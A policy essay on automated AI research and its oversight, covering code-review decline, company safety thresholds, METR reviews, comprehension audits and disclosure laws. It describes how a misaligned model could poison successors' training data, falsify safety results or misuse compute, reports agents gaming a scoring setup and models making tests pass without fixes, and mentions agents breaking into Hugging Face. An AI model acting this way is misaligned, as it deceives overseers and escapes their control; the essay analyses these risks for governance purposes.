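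Other sceptics doubt the idea of self-improvement itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. Progress on tasks with checkable answers does not show that a model is gaining the other abilities it would need to improve itself. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that were clearly failing.

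Those failures are a serious objection to forecasts that AI will soon run research without people. They matter less for the danger of attacks, because people can choose the problems and let AI do the rest. Current training methods also suit hacking well, because an attack either works or fails, so the results can be checked. The objection is much stronger against the idea that one company or state could suddenly get years ahead of everyone else, because that would probably require AI systems that can recognise a dead end and start again.

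## Human oversight inside AI companies

Automated research could also weaken AI companies' control over their own systems. To oversee research, people need to understand it well enough to notice problems and stop them, and this gets harder as they do less of the work themselves.

### How oversight weakens

Before programmers merge a change into shared software, a colleague usually reads and comments on it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured how this practice has changed in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate, and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use.

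If a contributor submits 2.8 times as much code and each line gets 0.46 times as many comments, reviewers write about 1.3 times as many comments in total. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of changes, but it suggests that reviewers are working about as hard as before and have not kept up with the growth in code.

Someone still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For accounts that submit very large numbers of changes automatically, the share reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% in a fixed set of active projects. Frontier companies keep their code private, so their figures could be higher or lower, but some of their staff describe the same trend. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

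People may also lose the skills they need to review code. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not much faster on average. For now, companies can rely on engineers who learned the work before AI did it, but they may struggle to train replacements.

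One remedy is to have AI systems check the work. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read the first copy's output. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it may catch bugs that a hurried person would miss. But two copies of a model are likely to share blind spots, so if the first misunderstands what a researcher wanted, the second may make the same mistake and approve the result.

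When one AI system writes code and another approves it, there may be nobody at the company who can explain the code. Less reading does not by itself mean a loss of control, since managers have always approved work that they did not check line by line. But when an engineer wrote the code, a manager could ask that engineer to explain it.

### How a misaligned model could affect its successors

Errors in AI research can outlast the model that made them, because the research produces the next model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a misaligned system could exploit this. It could pass on unintended aims through training data it writes for other models, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report bad behaviour by models it is asked to grade. It could also use the company's computers for unauthorised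 work.

Suppose model A writes part of the training data for model B and also grades B's behaviour. If A has an unintended aim, B may learn it from the data, and A's grades will not reveal it. B then helps to build model C, which may inherit the aim. To remove it from C, people would have to notice it, trace it back through two generations and retrain. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws in a trained model are costly to fix and may be impossible to detect.

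A model could also unintentionally leave faults in its successor's training code, because models sometimes make a failing test pass without fixing the underlying problem. The evidence for such shortcuts is much stronger than the evidence for deliberate sabotage, which Clymer and colleagues present only as plausible. Similar safeguards would help against both.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that a company's agents can harm an outside organisation. It did not show that a model had sabotaged its successors, or that AI systems generally want to escape human control. Cotra considers METR's finding about Anthropic's pace a much more important update about AI risk than the break-in. Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent high-profile incidents involved models that companies had not yet released, so rules that apply only at public release would have come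 too late.

### What company thresholds trigger

A safety framework is meant to specify in advance when a company needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Most of the debate about automated research concerns three of these developers, which set quite different capability thresholds (levels of model ability that trigger safeguards).

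| Framework | Threshold for automated research | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A model could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress | Closer recording and monitoring of development, security research, alignment assessments, reviewed risk reports |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
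| OpenAI, version 2, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | AI substantially speeds up progress compared with historical rates, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Stronger security and a safety review that also covers large-scale internal use |

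OpenAI's "Critical" level has the strictest consequence, but reaching it through faster progress requires progress to become five times as fast. Anthropic's threshold comes much earlier and does not require a halt. Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". All three frameworks include stronger security, which makes a model harder to steal but doesn't help staff understand what the model is doing.

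On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the earlier one covers only a single model, not where the company's research is heading.

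Part of the policy's response is what Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", in which the company would record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. People would have records to consult, but they would also depend more on AI to check AI.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company finished another planned measure, an automated system for testing its safeguards against biological misuse. The system protects the public from dangerous users but does little to keep researchers informed about the research.

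In its filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it has no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*). The company is considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Companies decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold, so it matters whether outsiders can check their reasoning. METR has twice reviewed what Anthropic's risk reports say about automated research.

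In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. Anthropic's reason was that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

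The most reassuring answer to the key question was that a model good enough to replace such a researcher was "unlikely" within three months, which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 participants had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. Five participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it noted that following up only on worrying answers could bias the result.

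METR also thought Anthropic had set the wrong test, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose only the overall direction. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim, but still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on METR's own test results and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

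The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November and covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are consistent, since an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. METR's conclusion left much less room for error than Anthropic's argument in February, which was about whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

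METR also became more independent between the two reviews. In May, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It had the same right in October over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing from the May or October review. In November, it could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions. METR still relies on Anthropic for access.

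### Why "twice as fast" is hard to apply

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy could be read as referring to a doubling of either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the pace. If labour and experiment computing are weighted equally, as Cotra weights them, doubling researchers' productivity makes algorithmic progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

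Anthropic then has to decide how much of the increase comes from AI. Suppose progress is 2.1 times as fast as before, and more staff and computing would have made it 1.5 times as fast without AI. AI's contribution is then a factor of 1.4, because 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1. The 1.5 is an estimate, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The policy requires only that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and two careful reviewers could disagree about whether 1.4 is enough. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration, which Anthropic has to forecast.

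Measurement also takes time. If the pace doubles in January and the company needs six months of new models to be sure, by July it will have made as much progress as it used to make in a year. Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that it previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. The policy reduces this delay by letting the company act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. But outsiders cannot check that judgement without the forecasts behind it, which Anthropic has kept private.

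Testing each model separately doesn't avoid the problem. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to reach that judgment.

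Some researchers doubt that a precise threshold can capture the danger. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. But if the threshold is vague, a company can always argue that it has not reached it yet. Financial incentives could bias a company's judgement of whether it has reached a threshold in either direction. Reaching one can bring costly safeguards, but as 杨 observes, it also lets a company that is about to sell shares advertise its technical strength.

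A company could avoid some of these arguments by acting when the upper end of its estimate reaches 2. If it waited for the low end of METR's range to rise from 1.3 to 2, the best guess would by then be about 3. Acting on the upper end would cause more false alarms, but these matter little when the response is better record-keeping and more safety testing, and would matter much more if the threshold triggered a halt.

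### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers in the United States, China and Canada, proposed four safeguards in April 2025 after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They say the first two should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. They define this as the point when giving up its agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its researchers and software engineers.

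If AI makes each person *m* times as productive, giving it up divides the company's effective labour by *m*, while the layoffs halve it. The company has therefore passed the threshold once *m* exceeds 2. Cotra and Anthropic's staff estimate speed-ups of 10 to 12 times, so Anthropic has probably passed the threshold, even if overconfidence has greatly inflated those estimates.

The first safeguard is for developers to thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models. They should not let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. This takes expensive staff time, and the cost grows as AI does more work. Companies benefit from understanding their own products, but a company that reads everything carefully may fall behind one that does not, so this safeguard is probably the easiest to erode gradually.

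The second is to detect agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. Companies have good reasons to do this anyway, because computing is among their largest costs and wasted capacity delays other research. But if checks slow down legitimate experiments, researchers will want exceptions.

The other two safeguards should be in place later, by the time AI agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and with help from only a handful of people. Clymer and colleagues are not sure AI will ever reach this second threshold. They define a catastrophic capability as one that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

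A company should quickly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally. Writing such a report takes very little effort. The company would mainly worry that officials might intervene or leak the information to rivals. Few companies would volunteer bad news unless their competitors had to report theirs too, which is the main argument for legal reporting duties.

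The fourth safeguard is security strong enough to stop highly capable attackers, disloyal staff or the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software. It is likely to be the most expensive of the four, because it would take years of work and go far beyond current practice. Strict access rules would also slow down ordinary research. Companies want to keep their models from competitors, but they would bear only a small part of the harm if a stolen model helped someone attack the public. They are therefore likely to spend less on security than the public would want.

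The four safeguards are not binding, and Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action. They also say most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that started when the paper appeared would not have those practices ready until after April 2027.

### Comprehension audits

The first safeguard requires developers to understand their own research but gives no way to check whether they do. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it. Those who directed the work and accepted its results have to answer for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

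The auditors study the contribution before telling the team about the audit, and then give too little notice for anyone to learn the work from scratch. The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and might last up to ninety minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the contribution, at least one team member must be able to explain what the team built, why it made its main decisions and what it found. The team does not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do this reliably.

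A team can pass, pass on the condition that it fixes a minor gap, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the company would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and withdraw the affected releases. An appeal does not lift the pause. Individual employees should face no penalty, because people who fear for their jobs are more likely to bluff.

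Auditors would not need to examine everything. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, and auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits will find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same probability takes 90 audits. Random audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but they are a poor way to find a single act of sabotage. If one contribution in a thousand contained sabotage, 17 random audits would include that contribution only 1.7% of the time.

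The audits also have a gap where a misaligned model could do the most lasting damage. A team could explain which AI-written data it used to train a new model, and why, without knowing what aims the model had learned from that data. The team would still pass, because the audits do not require people to explain a model's inner workings.

Seventeen ninety-minute meetings with four employees each would take only about 100 hours of staff time per quarter, plus preparation by auditors with rare expertise. All the other teams would need much more time to understand their own work in case the auditors chose it. At a company that merges eight times as much code as it used to, this could cancel out a large part of the gain from automation. A failure before a major release could set the company back far more.

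A company therefore has strong reasons to keep the audits narrow or choose lenient auditors. Outside auditors may go along with this if they depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection is a law requiring audits by someone the company did not choose. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, though neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

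There is little experience to draw on so far. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot at one frontier company, with no binding restrictions on its research or releases. A company would agree to this more readily, but it would postpone the hardest test, which is whether a company would hold back a valuable model because its staff could not explain how they had built it.

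## What companies must disclose about automated research

Comprehension audits are still a proposal, but companies must already report some information by law about the models they use internally. California, New York and the European Union all require large developers to consider the risks of internal deployment. Regulators learn how a company says it manages those risks, but very little about how much of its research is automated or how fast that research is progressing.

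### Why release is a poor trigger

Product safety rules usually take effect when a company puts something on the market. Suppose an AI company finishes a model in January and uses it for research until June, when it switches to a better model that the first one helped build. If the company never sells the January model, a rule triggered by release never applies to it. If the company later sells the better model, the rule takes effect only after the research that produced that model is finished.

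Releasing a model also produces information about it that no law requires. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that customers report problems with released models, researchers test them, and journalists and rivals look for faults. None of this happens with an internal model, which may also have fewer safeguards. Companies sometimes internally use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal research agent may also be able to change experimental code or start a training run.

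Regulators in other dangerous industries get involved earlier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear facilities, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing a drug on people.

### What California, New York and the EU require

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Their rules on internal deployment are nearly identical. Both define deployment as giving a third party access to a model, so the public report on a new model is due only when the company releases it. But large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review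 these assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it is less clear about the models inside them, because it mentions models only in connection with placing them on the market. However, one of the Act's recitals treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models that companies use internally for real work. They also argue that the Act's exemption for systems built solely for scientific research does not extend to speeding up work on commercial models.

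| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | General safety framework; detailed reports only for models on the market |
| Safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |
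| When a changed model needs a new disclosure or assessment | Company sets the criteria | Company sets the criteria | When the company has reason to think the change undermines its safety case |

Kwon and Casper conclude that, for purely internal models, European regulators will mostly see the general framework, not the detailed reports of test results and capabilities. Arguably, a model that counts as on the market under the recital needs a detailed report too. No one has tested either reading, so the European rules could be stricter or weaker than the American ones.

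### Where these rules stop short

Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use. A company could let a few researchers try a new model, then a whole team, then every agent on its research platform, without clearly triggering a review at any point. Lawmakers could instead base the trigger on how the company uses the model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Kwon and Casper note that regulators would then depend on the company's description of that use. A limit on the total computing a model may use before review would be easier to check, but it might not match the risk.

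Companies also decide which changes are large enough to report. Suppose a company updates an internal model every week, each update makes it 2% better at research, and the company reports only changes above 5%. After 13 weeks the model is 29% better, but no single update was large enough to report. The quarterly summary comes at the end of that period, and this schedule leaves regulators further behind as AI progress speeds up.

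Neither state has an independent way to check what it receives. The laws require summaries but not the underlying test results or logs. California has no register of large developers. New York requires them to register every two years, so officials there know whom to ask, but the register does not list the models developers run internally.

The Institute for Progress says neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of the clearest recent failures of internal control, but the institute says neither law would have required OpenAI to report it.

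Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for concerns and give monthly updates on their response to each one. Its protections cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a training team who notices an agent tampering with an experiment might not qualify. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protections. Even with good protection, an employee has to recognise the problem, know that it matters to a regulator and be willing to risk their career to report it.

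### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the best-known bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The July version would have required companies to explain publicly how they review risks before deploying a model internally, to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include loss of control and, in some cases, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

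A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count as loss of control. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after that incident. But a company whose research had doubled in speed, or whose staff no longer understood their own code, would have no incident to report unless something went visibly wrong.

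Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though the two are still talking. It also describes two other serious bills, both new. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with Republican support, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment.

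The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the problem of unreleased models, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

Two narrower bills also cover internal research. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This is the only trigger in these bills aimed at research automation itself, but it applies to what a model does "when unprompted". Researchers normally tell their agents what to work on, so a company could argue that even extensive automation falls outside the rule.

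The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report AI security flaws, legal violations or dangers to the public. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft included protection against retaliation, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The Incident Reporting and Whistleblower Protection Acts had not become law by August, and neither is among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues consider serious contenders for a frontier AI law.

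### Regular reports on automation

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that ARI's plan require companies to report on automated research even when nothing has gone wrong. The plan borrows from the rules for companies listed on the US stock market, which file quarterly reports and announce important changes in between. AI developers would file confidential reports on research automation every quarter and report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

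The filings would rely on figures that outsiders can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of AI output that people examine. Companies could add their own estimates of how many researchers their agents replace, but only as a supplement. They would also have to report whether human oversight is meaningful, which depends partly on whether supervisors can intervene before AI output enters the wider research process and whether they have too much output to assess properly.

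Suppose a company reports that people examined 20% of its agents' code changes. An examiner picks 100 changes at random and finds a record of human review for only five. If the 20% figure were true, a count that low would occur less than once in a thousand samples. This kind of sampling could not test a claim that AI had made researchers twelve times as productive. A record of review also does not prove that the reviewer understood the code, so a comprehension audit would help.

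OpenAI proposed its own federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026. It says policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and asks CAISI to treat this gap as urgent. Developers would share relevant measurements with CAISI, and certified outside assessors would periodically examine highly capable internal deployments and how companies monitor them. Each large developer would also hire an independent auditor every year.

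The blueprint is weakest on incidents, because companies would have to report only those "involving deployed models". It is unclear whether this includes internal deployment. If it doesn't, OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face a month later under its own proposal, because the agents responsible were running on unreleased models. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. ARI would let states go further than federal law, and none of the three main bills now in Congress would override stronger state laws.

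### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 indicators of research automation in their March paper. Some measure how much of the work AI does, and others measure whether people are keeping up with it. The last column of the table lists weaknesses from the paper and simple ways a company could exploit them.

| Indicator | What it measures | What a change would suggest | How a company could distort it |
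|---|---|---|---|
| Use of computing | Computing that goes to internal agents, experiments, training and customers | A larger share for internal agents suggests more automation | Label agents' work as experiments or evaluation |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on hands-on research, directing AI and reviewing its output | A shift towards directing AI suggests more automation; less review suggests weaker oversight | Count quick approvals as review |
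| Defects in AI-generated work | Share of sampled code and analyses with faults, by type of human review | More defects suggest that oversight is falling behind | Define defects narrowly or look less hard for them |
| Attempts at subversion | Number and severity of cases in which AI sabotages research or hides misbehaviour | More cases suggest a need for more oversight | Record them as misunderstood instructions |
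| AI permissions | Actions that AI may take without human approval, such as starting a training run | A longer list means that mistakes could matter more | Require approval on paper but approve everything |

No single indicator is reliable, so Chan and colleagues recommend using several together. They also propose experiments in which a model is told to sabotage research in a test environment, to measure how often the company's monitoring catches it. Suppose a company's monitoring catches 80% of these staged attempts and records 20 real ones in a year. The true number is about 25. The next year it records only 10 real attempts, but it now catches just 25% of staged ones, so the true number is about 40. The public would see recorded attempts fall by half, although real attempts had risen by 60%. These estimates assume that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, which may not be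 true.

As with capability thresholds, companies have reasons both to understate and to exaggerate automation. They could also define the same activity differently without intending to mislead, which would make their figures hard to compare. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could run the staff surveys and ask the same questions at every company.

Most of the indicators also show automation only after it has happened. Automating the last task that holds back the rest could greatly speed up progress but would barely change the share of tasks that AI does. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a small change in these figures as proof that little has happened.

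### Who should see what

Some of these figures are trade secrets. A breakdown of computing use reveals to rivals how much computing power a company has and how productive its research is. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing the computing power behind their training runs in 2024. A detailed list of AI permissions could help an attacker find weak points. By contrast, the number of researchers is partly visible on LinkedIn, and companies often publish benchmark results to advertise their models.

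The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish much more about their research, but it opposes a legal requirement. It would limit mandatory public disclosure to how companies manage risk, including their safety frameworks and documents describing how their models should behave. It thinks the commercial risks of publication are mostly manageable, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general science. However, details of a new breakthrough could help a foreign rival catch up. It also says policy should avoid disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries.

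The danger of helping rivals is a good argument against forcing companies to publish everything, but under a voluntary system, the companies with the most worrying figures have the most reason to keep them private. That danger is much smaller if only the government sees the figures. ARI's plan seems better because it makes reporting compulsory but keeps the filings confidential, and requires public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight.

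Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals offer limited protection when the industry has so few companies. If five companies use an average of 30% of their computing for internal agents, a company that uses 20% can work out that the other four average 32.5%. Totals would also do little to help a regulator who needs to know which company has stopped reviewing its agents' work.

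Under a workable division, companies would publish their safety frameworks, general information about oversight and accounts of serious incidents. They would give the government figures on computing use, AI permissions and the gap between their internal and public models. Auditors would need the underlying logs and test results, most of which could stay at the company. The auditors' conclusions should reach the government without the company's edits, because METR's redacted evidence shows how little outsiders can learn when the company decides what they may see.

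Confidential filings could still leak, and a database with the research details of every leading AI company would be valuable to spies. ARI therefore wants security that matches the sensitivity of the filings, and exemptions from freedom of information requests. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle confidential information. Those examples show that such a system is possible, but building one for AI would require secure facilities and expert staff.

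The burden on companies varies by indicator. They already keep records of computing, spending and headcount, but tracking defects in AI-generated work would require new systems and more staff time. ARI's plan would cover only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, so most start-ups would be exempt. For companies of that size, quarterly reporting looks manageable, but a full safety assessment after every small update to an internal model would be much harder to justify. The plan would also protect companies that correct honest mistakes and would never penalise a truthful disclosure in itself.

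### Auditors, inspectors and CAISI

The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. To keep auditors from depending on the companies they examine, ARI proposes that the government do all the examinations at first and bring in private auditors only once enough good ones exist. Companies would then pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator. The regulator would assign some of the auditors, rotate them and limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one company.

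Government staff who work inside a company can also see things that an annual audit would miss. ARI's model is the Federal Reserve, whose standing teams supervise the largest banks. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier companies to follow their main research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk. An inspector who is there every week could notice when a review meeting becomes a formality. But inspectors may grow close to the people they supervise or hope to work for the company later, so ARI would rotate government teams too and restrict moves between regulators and companies.

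All of this depends on the government having enough capable people. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could not block them, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that this requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. It adds that, with roughly five frontier companies, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

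The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for CAISI, along with direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official. The budget comes to about $457,000 per employee, which would have to cover computing and secure facilities as well as pay. As a rough guide to the workload, METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, or about 27.5 staff-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take about 550 staff-weeks a year, or about a dozen full-time staff.

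CAISI could probably manage that on the proposed budget. But METR studied one question at a cooperative company and did not test the unreleased models itself. CAISI would also have to evaluate models for biological and cyber risks, develop standards and advise other agencies, so the Institute for Progress calls its figures a minimum. The institute also wants CAISI to pay companies for some safety work, for example by subsidising computing for their alignment teams. That could produce useful research, but CAISI might find it harder to report failures at a company whose safety work it funds.

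## Safety measures that leave the pace of research alone

Disclosure lets governments see what companies are doing, but it does not protect anyone alone. Some measures can protect people without limiting the pace of research. Companies can use AI for safety research, and governments can pay for better defences. Developers can give defenders a new model before attackers have a comparable one, and governments can try to keep the more cautious developers ahead. But protection has to improve about as fast as the danger does.

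Suppose a dangerous ability is 30 months away at today's pace, and a safeguard against it needs 24 months of safety research. The safeguard would be ready six months early. Now suppose automation makes capability research five times as fast but safety research only three times as fast:

30 ÷ 5 = 6 months until the dangerous ability

24 ÷ 3 = 8 months until the safeguard

The safeguard is now two months late, even though safety research is going three times as fast as before. To finish on time, safety researchers would need to work four times as fast as before, or to have done six months of the work before the acceleration began. A head start can therefore make up for slower progress, but not indefinitely, because each year at these speeds produces five years of capability research and three years of safety research, measured at today's pace.

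These speeds are only an illustration. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of capabilities progress has roughly doubled, but safety has no accepted equivalent of the indices METR used.

### Using AI for safety research

An April 2026 experiment with Claude agents is still one of the clearest tests of automated safety research. A stronger model had to learn from a weak supervisor's imperfect judgements which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the weak supervisor stood in for people, who may one day have to train models more capable than they are. The Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between the supervisor and the stronger model, while two human researchers closed 23%.

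Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the stronger model could reach 80% if trained on correct answers. The human researchers' result of 23% would then mean a score of 64.6%, and the agents' 97% would mean 79.4%. The Institute for Progress calls the 23% and 97% figures a "performance improvement", which makes them easy to misread.

The two researchers tuned four existing methods. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days on a budget of about $18,000. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion and shared its findings with the others. When Anthropic left out the separate suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

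The 97% figure probably overstates the agents' performance somewhat. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some agents cheated by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

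The gains carried over to some other settings but not all. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, the latter twice the human result. Another method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had recovered 78% of the gap. If they are right, the trial is only weak evidence about the method that reached 97%.

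A larger experiment in August had better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults to correct in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

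The agents took about six hours on average to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to propose a method and no chance to revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is still impressive, given that the system cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding compute for training, and the researchers were paid $150.

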